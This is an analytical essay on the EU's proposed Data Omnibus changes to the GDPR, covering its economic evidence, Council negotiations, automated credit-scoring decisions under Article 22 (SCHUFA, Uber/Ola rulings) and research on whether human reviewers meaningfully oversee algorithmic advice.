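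Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that EU rules have become too complicated but disputes the remedy, arguing that companies and customers invest in markets where they can rely on the protections and predict how regulators will enforce them. If Berjon is right, a badly drafted exemption could cost businesses more than the rule it replaces, because they would have to litigate its meaning.

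### What economists have measured

Most economic studies of the GDPR compare companies or users before and after it began to apply in May 2018, often with Americans as the comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found that EU technology companies had 17.6 percent fewer venture capital deals per week and raised 39.6 percent less in an average deal, relative to US companies. These are large effects, but the data covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American companies with European customers also had to comply, which makes them an imperfect comparison group.

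In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. Losing even unpopular apps matters because nobody can predict which new app will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. The researchers used a model of demand and estimated that the GDPR reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. They did not count any privacy benefit, so a flashlight app that closes because it can no longer sell its users' locations counts only as a loss.

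*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compares EU companies with similar American ones using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. The EU companies stored 26 percent less data and processed 15 percent less. The researchers calculated that these companies behaved as if data had become 20 percent more expensive, a figure Draghi used in 2025 to call for a simpler GDPR. The increase applies only to data, so if data make up 5 percent of a company's costs, its total costs rise by 1 percent. Data minimisation is also partly intended to make companies store less.

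Consent also makes the GDPR's effects harder to measure, because sales to customers who refuse tracking can go unrecorded. *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024), by Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver, covered 1,084 online firms and found a drop of about 12 percent in recorded page views and sales to EU users. A shop's recorded sales would fall by the same amount if 12 percent of its customers refused tracking but kept buying. The researchers concluded that some of the decline was real and some came from missing data.

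The reformers have better evidence on small companies. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. They estimate that the GDPR cut exposed companies' profits by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. The fall in profits was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, but there was no significant effect on large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors just after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted in advertising.

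Some evidence also points to benefits from the GDPR. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that an online travel intermediary could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers once people could refuse tracking, so many evidently wanted this choice. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the industry's loss. These findings do not put a value on the benefit, and none of these studies estimates what it is worth to correct a false debt, avoid a data leak or challenge a refused loan.

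The evidence supports the claim that the GDPR imposed real costs, particularly on small companies. The evidence is much weaker for AI, since most of the data come from advertising, apps and websites in the years around 2018. No study in this literature compares European AI developers with similar developers that were not subject to the GDPR.

### The Data Omnibus in the Council

The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, changed direction repeatedly on the Data Omnibus. Its first compromise, in February 2026, deleted the Commission's new definition of personal data. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* treated this deletion as the end of the reform. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion and the removal of the changes to Article 22.

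In April the governments also rejected Article 88c, the Commission's article on AI and legitimate interest. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. The same April text restored a milder change on automated decisions. By June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Cypriot Presidency had presented five compromise texts, and the draft amended fourteen articles of the GDPR.

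Germany and seven other states then asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. More than 30 business associations had also asked for a delay, arguing in FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) that speed should not come at the expense of competitiveness. After Ireland took over the Presidency in July, the AI article returned as Article 88bis. The governments' ambassadors reached agreement on 21 October, after failing to do so on 7 October. The result, document 14756/26, is a 179-page negotiating mandate, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

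The main changes for AI and automated decisions are these:

| Subject | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data (Article 4) | Information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Definition unchanged, but a new article on pseudonymised data |
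| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Prohibited unless a contract, law or explicit consent permits them | Permitted in the same three cases; a contract can justify automation even if a human could decide | April draft: prohibition stays, with a recital on contractual necessity |
| Sensitive data in AI (Article 9) | Prohibited outside listed exceptions, none specific to AI | Exception for data that remain despite efforts to avoid them | Exception for incidental, residual data, with more safeguards |
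| Legitimate interest for AI | General test in Article 6 | Article 88c names AI development and operation, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis names them too, with the right to object under Article 21 |
| Access requests (Article 12) | Controller may refuse if manifestly unfounded or excessive | Also if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Easier to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests |

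### When coded data stop being personal

Companies often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Suppose SCHUFA pseudonymised 100,000 loan records and sold them, without the key, to a software company that wanted to train its own credit model. SCHUFA could still identify every borrower, but the software company might not be able to.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for everyone who receives them. Their status depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The Commission presented its new definition of personal data as a clarification in line with this ruling. But under that definition, data would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the people. A software company could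 sell records to a bank that could match them with its own customers, and still treat the sale as outside the GDPR. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, considers the Commission's approach correct in principle. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed it in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The regulators were right at least about the resale example, because the text would have protected a company that knowingly supplied data to someone able to identify people.

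The Council's mandate keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds Article 25a. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under this article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data again, so the sale to the bank would fall under the GDPR. A company that handles the data on another's instructions always remains covered.

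This is an improvement, but the software company could still train its model without needing a legal ground and without having to minimise data or answer borrowers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the Council has left the definition unchanged only on the surface. Much would depend on how hard it is to identify someone from the date, amount and place of a loan. The mandate tasks the EDPB with explaining what pseudonymisation and anonymisation must achieve in practice.

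### Automated decisions and contracts

Article 22 lets a company automate a significant decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. Regulators have read the word strictly, so a lender whose staff could reasonably decide on applications has trouble showing that it needs full automation. The Commission's proposed text would have settled this in lenders' favour by stating that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it. A recital added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

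The Commission also rewrote the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of cases in which companies may make them. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The new wording could still matter in court, because judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret a list of permissions more broadly.

The Council's April draft kept the prohibition and dealt with contractual necessity in a recital. A recital is weaker than a change to the article because it can guide judges but cannot override the text. Neither Cornelißen nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the main changes in the October mandate, which suggests that the Council did not return to the Commission's version. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* lists the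 retreat on Article 22 as one of the Council's main improvements.

A recital could still make a practical difference to borrowers. A bank that now has a clerk confirm each refusal to stay outside Article 22 might decide it no longer needs the clerk. Applicants would then lose the human review before the decision and could demand one only afterwards.

### Sensitive data in AI training

Text collected from the web contains details about people's health, religion and politics. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition in Article 9. Taken literally, this makes it very difficult to train a large language model lawfully. The reformers' complaint is strongest here, because a developer may have no use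 for the sensitive data and no reliable way to find all of it.

The Commission's proposal would require the developer to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council's version covers only data that remain in the training set incidentally. Cornelißen reports that a developer may keep them only if deletion is technically impossible. This is stricter than a disproportionate-effort test, under which a developer could argue that retraining a model costs too much.

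The exception would not let a credit agency use health records to predict who will repay, because the agency would be collecting them on purpose. The exception also doesn't give people much help in checking compliance. Someone who suspects that a model contains her medical history cannot see the training data, and she may learn of a failure to comply only from the model's output.

### Legitimate interest for AI

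AI developers already rely on legitimate interest to train models, and the EDPB accepts that they sometimes can. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would have stated in the GDPR that legitimate interest can cover both the development and the operation of AI. It kept the balancing test and required safeguards, including data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right to object. The EDPB and the EDPS were prepared to accept the idea if the law contained safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The Council's position in April was therefore stricter than that of the regulators.

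When the Irish Presidency revived the article, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems warned that AI companies would be free to use everything people had ever entered into digital systems, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' unions in ETUCE, objects on behalf of pupils and staff. Pupils are a good example because they do not choose their school's software and can hardly stop using it.

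After the October vote, Schrems's organisation, noyb, called the result "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that Article 88bis would automatically give companies an overriding interest whenever they use data for AI, including data about people who were never their customers. Cornelißen argues that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest. Cornelißen's reading seems better, though a company would surely cite the new article as proof that legislators considered AI training legitimate in general. That would make it harder for a regulator to find that the person's rights prevail.

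noyb also argues that the safeguards only repeat duties that exist already. According to Cornelißen, the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground, whereas today it mainly covers legitimate interest and public tasks. That is an addition, but a small one, because most AI training on people's data would rely on legitimate interest anyway. On another point the Council's text is weaker than the Commission's. Under Article 21 a person must normally object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The Commission had offered an objection without conditions.

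The article would change little for credit scoring, since the Court of Justice already thought legitimate interest might justify SCHUFA's processing. But a company that replaced an old formula with machine learning could cite the article, which did not apply to the formula, even if the new system was riskier.

It is also doubtful that European start-ups would gain the most. noyb expects the largest benefit to go to companies such as Google and Meta, which have collected data for decades. Article 88bis would save start-ups legal fees, but it would also give large platforms firmer permission to use data that start-ups do not have. The studies showing that the GDPR hurt small companies most do not settle this, because they measured the cost of compliance and not the value of permission to train AI on personal data.

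### Access requests and workers

Some people use the GDPR's right of access to put pressure on companies. The Commission gave the examples of someone who provokes a refusal in order to demand compensation and someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for payment. Its proposal would let a company refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than data protection. The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, whereas today it must prove it.

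But honest people also request their data for other purposes. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of her medical records even if she wanted them for a claim against her dentist. A borrower like OQ asks for her data because she wants a loan. If a company could treat that as abuse, the right would fail when people need it most.

*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) summarises a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Dutch courts rejected Uber's argument that this was an abuse, but under the Commission's wording Uber could have made the argument again with a better chance of success.

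The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests. Cornelißen notes that the Council's press release leaves open how far this goes. A rule limited to extortion and deliberate harassment would address the companies' reasonable complaint without affecting borrowers or drivers.

### The remaining changes and the missing assessment

The mandate would also require companies to report a data breach to the regulator only if it probably creates a high risk for people, and would give them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Council also supports lighter duties to inform people in some low-risk situations, exemptions for scientific research and a new exception for biometric verification. Websites could use certain cookies, such as those that measure their own audience, without consent. Most of these changes would save some paperwork and do little harm to people affected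 by automated decisions.

Critics also object to the procedure. The Commission proposed the Data Omnibus without a full impact assessment and, according to noyb, without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission answers that it made only targeted changes and left the level of protection as it was. The Irish Presidency also promised lower compliance costs and high privacy standards. These assurances might justify skipping an assessment for breach deadlines, but they are much less convincing for the definition of personal data, because every duty in the GDPR depends on it.

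Supporters of business also had reason to want an assessment. Germany asked for one and, according to Rudl, voted against the mandate with Austria and Estonia. Its objections were mostly about cookies and protecting trade secrets, so the vote was hardly a defence of stricter privacy rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's reforms too slow, while digital rights groups thought they went too far.

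### Parliament

The European Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal's parts on the GDPR and online privacy. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades these amendments by their effect on privacy. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy. In GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left all have positive scores. The grades reflect campaigners' views of what protects privacy, but they show how far apart the groups are.

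Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. In March 2026 the heads of government urged both to agree on all pending simplification laws by the end of the year. The Data Omnibus will miss that deadline, and the GDPR's existing rules will apply until an amended version takes effect.

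## Which automated decisions the law covers, and whether human review protects people

Until the EU adopts the Data Omnibus, a lender that wants software to refuse loans must comply with the current Article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers fewer decisions than its reputation suggests, because a lender can often avoid it by having an employee review each refusal before sending it. It therefore matters a great deal whether this review protects applicants.

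### What Article 22 requires

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies under three conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing (which can include profiling), and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR doesn't define "decision" or specify how large the effect must be. Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, published draft guidelines. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, the guidelines count effects on someone's vote, freedom of association or contractual rights as legal effects.

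It is harder to say whether the law covers decisions about smaller matters. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), points out that companies also use credit scores when customers want to pay by invoice. A customer who can pay by card instead loses little if refused, but one with no card and no savings may be unable to buy a washing machine.

A company may still take such decisions in three cases. The first is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Regulators read this strictly and require the company to consider whether a less intrusive method would do, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. In their final guidelines of 2018, the regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to discard the irrelevant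 ones. This reasoning depends on volume, so it would hardly apply to a bank with forty applications a day.

In the second case, EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. In the third, the person gives explicit consent. Consent must also be freely given, so a bank that turns away everyone who refuses automation will have trouble relying on it. The bank would realistically have to offer a human alternative, which it could then have offered to everybody.

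Where a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It sets no deadline for the human reviewer and doesn't require the reviewer to look at the whole file again. A right to an explanation appears only in the preamble, though the right of access has since partly filled that gap.

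Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in both cases. A life insurer that could show contractual necessity would therefore still need consent before its software set a price from someone's medical history. The rule may also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as the name of a person's partner, because the Court of Justice held in *OT* (2022) that such data count as sensitive.

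### A prohibition or a right to refuse

The words "right not to be subject" could mean either that the law prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, or that a company may automate decisions until someone objects.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose a bank receives 50,000 applications a year and 1 percent of applicants would object to automation if they could. On the first reading, the bank would need an exception to automate any of the 50,000 decisions, while on the second it could automate 49,500 of them without one.

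The Working Party interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, as Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* explains. This alarmed some practitioners. IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* argues that a simple right to opt out had become a full ban, which could harm many organisations that use these tools at scale. The practitioners pointed out that Article 22 is in the chapter on individual rights, and that where legislators wanted a ban, as for sensitive data in Article 9, they wrote that processing "shall be prohibited".

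The exceptions support the opposite reading, and I think they settle the question for most readers of the article, because it would be strange to require explicit consent if silence were already enough to allow the decision.

 A right to human intervention would also add little if everyone could simply refuse the automated decision in the first place.

In 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle" that individuals don't have to invoke. The Court gave hardly any reasons beyond a reference to its Advocate General, the independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule. The prohibition therefore protects borrowers who have never heard of Article 22, and a regulator can act against a lender even if no applicant has complained.

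### How a score became a decision

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the SCHUFA case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judges went through the article's three conditions in turn. SCHUFA argued that only its clients made decisions. If the Court had accepted this defence, scoring would have counted only as preparation.

The Court read "decision" broadly. Under the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the term can cover the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay. The judges dealt with the second condition in one paragraph, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. This step matters because the Court asked whether the scoring, rather than the bank's refusal, was automated. A clerk at the bank could therefore no longer take the score outside Article 22 merely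 by signing the refusal letter.

The clerk's role matters again under the third condition. A score has no effect by itself, but it affects a person significantly if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court took this phrase from the Wiesbaden judges, along with their finding on how often low scores led to refusal, so it never had to define how heavily a lender must rely on the score. That is the main weakness of the judgment. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the score, but the ruling leaves it largely unclear whether a bank that refuses 70 does.

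The Court supported this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that OQ had faced between the agency and the bank. The argument is persuasive, because without this reading companies could avoid Article 22 by buying the automated part of a decision from another company.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. A credit agency would have difficulty relying on consent or contract. OQ had no contract with SCHUFA, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might try to rely on the borrower's loan agreement with the bank. The remaining exception was national law, here Paragraph 31, which the Wiesbaden judges still had to examine. The Court added that such a law must provide for human intervention and a chance to contest the result, and may not fix in advance the balance between the agency's and the borrower's interests.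 If Paragraph 31 did not qualify as an exception, SCHUFA would automatically have been in breach of the prohibition.

Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency when lenders rely heavily on its scores. SCHUFA nevertheless welcomed the judgment, saying that it already advised clients not to base binding decisions on the score alone.

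### German scoring since the ruling

The German government proposed a new scoring rule in March 2024, but the bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early. Parliament eventually attached the rule to a consumer credit law dated 12 May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026). The new Paragraph 37a replaced Paragraph 31 on 20 November 2026, almost three years after the judgment.

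Paragraph 37a restricts the data agencies may use to calculate a score. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, bank account movements and address data among the excluded items. Under the old rule, an agency could use addresses as long as it also used other data.

Six days after the change, the German data protection authorities explained in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that they treat Paragraph 37a only as an exception to the prohibition. An agency still needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. If it relies on legitimate interest, it should take the policy behind the new limits into account, even where the score doesn't lead to an automated decision. This approach is sensible because EU law doesn't let Germany add its own conditions to legitimate interest, but a regulator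 can treat the legislators' judgement as relevant when it weighs the interests.

Civil courts were slower to change. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, found mostly "business as usual", with judges using new arguments to defend their old case law. In one exception, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to give a claimant information about her score (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

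The main obstacle for rejected applicants was proving that the score had been decisive, because the evidence was inside the bank. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this much easier in a case described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026). A man had received a letter with a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent out about him over twelve months. The table listed, with no explanation, probabilities that he would pay ranging from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, all sent to the same bank.

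The judges held that calculating a score is a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. The claimant has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse contract decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges were not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a score has in practice. They rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts.

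SCHUFA still won the appeal, at least formally. The lower court had thought it didn't matter whether the score had affected the man at all, and the Federal Court of Justice disagreed. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. One open point is SCHUFA's "base score", which the company says it calculates only for the person's own information. If that is true, the base score doesn't significantly affect anyone and Article 22 doesn't cover it.

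Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now look into the calculation only after it has hurt them. The court's reading follows from the text, which requires a significant effect, but it fits badly with a prohibition. When SCHUFA calculates a score, it can't know whether a lender will draw strongly on it, so the legality of the calculation depends on what another company does later. A statute that authorises scoring in advance, as Paragraph 37a does, removes some of this uncertainty for agencies but does much less for a borrower who wants to check her score before applying.

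SCHUFA's older system had six scores for different industries, built from more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek (2025). Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a single score with twelve criteria. Members of the Bundestag who questioned the government about the change that May wrote in Bundestag (2026) that people still depend on methods they can hardly understand. A score with twelve criteria is easier to check than one with 250, but knowing the criteria isn't enough to tell how a bank uses the score.

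### Uber, Ola and the symbolic human

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with companies that said a human was involved in their decisions. Drivers for the ride-hailing services Uber and Ola wanted to know how the companies' software managed their work. They were entitled to information about a system's logic only if that system made automated decisions, so the court had to decide which systems did.

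The district court had been cautious in March 2021. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision, which concerned deductions from drivers' pay. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call this the first time a Dutch court recognized a right to such an explanation. The court accepted Uber's account that employees, not software, had decided to deactivate drivers for fraud.

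On 4 April 2023 the appeal court went much further. In one of its three judgments, which WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises, the court treated Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares in advance as automated decision-making. In the Ola case, which WageIndicator also summarises, it reached the same conclusion about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides.

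The court was right to look at the system's effect on a driver's earnings. Uber could reasonably say that a single missed ride does not significantly affect anyone, but a driver's income consists of such rides. If the software offers a driver two fewer €12 fares each working day, she loses €480 over a month of 20 working days. If judges examined each decision separately, almost any system that makes decisions continuously would fall outside Article 22.

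The third judgment concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and shut out of the app. Uber told them that the decision was final, and most of the messages gave no specific details of what they had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber argued that members of a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court found this human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that they had any real influence on the outcome. WageIndicator notes that there had also been no personal contact with the drivers.

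Under the regulators' earlier guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having staff rubber-stamp a profile, and a reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". The appeal court in effect required the company to prove that its reviewers met this standard. The company should bear that burden, because a driver in London can't find out what a reviewer in Kraków looked at, or for how long.

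The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### One loan, three procedures

A single example shows how the two lines of cases apply together. An applicant has a low credit score because her file still contains a debt she has paid. The bank she applies to could handle her application in any of three ways.

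| Procedure | The bank's refusal | The agency's score | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below a cut-off | Automated | Automated, since the bank relies on it entirely | Article 22 rights against both |
| A clerk sees the score and refuses 98 of 100 applicants below the cut-off | Probably automated, unless the clerk really can and does reconsider | Automated, since the bank draws strongly on it | Article 22 rights against the agency, and probably the bank |
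| A clerk weighs the score against payslips, savings and a conversation, and refuses 60 of 100 | Not automated | Uncertain | Access and correction from both; Article 22 rights only if the score was decisive |

The SCHUFA judgment changed the applicant's position in the second procedure. Before it, the bank could say that its clerk made the decision, and the agency could say that the bank did. Now the applicant can go to the agency whether or not the clerk's work counts as meaningful. The draft guidelines had distinguished a loan decision that a human bases on an automated profile from one that an algorithm makes alone. The clerk who agrees with 98 of 100 scores illustrates the need for stronger guidance on this distinction, which Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, wanted regulators to provide.

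In the third procedure, it is unclear whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Sixty refusals out of 100 might mean that the score decides most cases, or that applicants with low scores also tend to have low incomes. In Germany the new presumption would help the applicant, and SCHUFA might have to ask the bank for its figures to rebut the presumption. A sensible test would compare applicants with similar payslips and savings but different scores. If their outcomes differ sharply, the bank is drawing strongly on the score.

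The law also gives the bank an odd incentive to move from the first procedure to the second. The change costs the bank some salaries, but it might take the bank's own refusal outside Article 22 if the clerk looks independent enough on paper. The applicant benefits only if the clerk notices that the debt was paid.

### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require, although lawmakers tend to assume that they will notice errors. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to introduce faulty algorithms and to blame the overseer afterwards. Policymakers still favor human review, which Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026)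 describes as the default safeguard in current American proposals, from the White House to state legislatures.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The radiologists were trained and could see the image themselves, so they had more to go on than a bank clerk who receives a score from SCHUFA.

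*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second study, however, they followed advice from either source more often when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group. This selective reliance is worse than blind trust in one respect, because the reviewer corrects the algorithm for some people and not for others.

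The third study, of civil servants, did not find the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud. If so, this alertness helps, but nobody knows how long it lasts.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, is the study closest to OQ's situation. They asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, from Germany and Italy, to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination, and the fairness of the decisions depended more on the system than on the people supervising it. In interviews, participants said they put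 their company's interests before fairness.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues studied 528 people who screened job applications. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of cases.

Advice can also change what people are trying to do. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to decide simulated bail and government loan cases. In the loan cases, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious, although nobody had told them to care more about defaults, and this reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. A clerk might therefore refuse a borrower she would have accepted without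 the score, and sincerely believe the decision was her own.

Participants in an artificial experiment risk nothing and may think less carefully than an official would. But field data from Poland are hardly more encouraging. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, and did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to Jędrzej Niklas's article *Poland* (2019), written for the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

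A perfect system would need no corrections, so a low rate of changes does not by itself prove that the clerks were careless. But suppose that 5 percent of the profiles were wrong and that every change the clerks made was a correction. They would still have caught only 58 of every 500 errors, or fewer than one in eight. Among the reasons why clerks made few changes, Niklas mentions a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

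### When review works

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared these with the correct scores. It found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

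The child welfare workers also seem to have made the system fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covers four years of decisions in the same setting. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent.

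The most plausible explanation is that hotline staff had information the score did not reflect, because they heard the caller and could read records. A bank clerk who receives only a score has nothing to compare it with. Because SCHUFA keeps its calculation secret, she also can't check whether it still counts a debt the applicant has paid. A clerk with other evidence can give it more weight than the score, but she can't correct the score itself. To get an error in the data corrected, the applicant needs a reviewer at the agency.

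Reviewers also need enough time. A clerk with 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. Green made the same point to the Financial Times about overseers with tight schedules and many cases, as the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) reports. Having reviewers think before they rely on a score can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested interfaces that did this with an AI's suggestions, for instance by having people make their own decision first. These interfaces reduced excessive reliance more than explanations did, but the 199 participants liked them less. They would probably also appeal less to a bank that bought software to save time.

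The regulators' guidelines emphasise the reviewer's authority to override a decision, but that authority means little if using it puts the reviewer at risk. A clerk's manager will see the loss if she overrides a low score and the borrower defaults, but nobody will know if she refuses someone who would have repaid. A clerk who wants to keep her job therefore has good reason to follow a low score even when she doubts it. A bank could reduce this pressure by judging clerks on how well they assess the evidence rather than on individual defaults.

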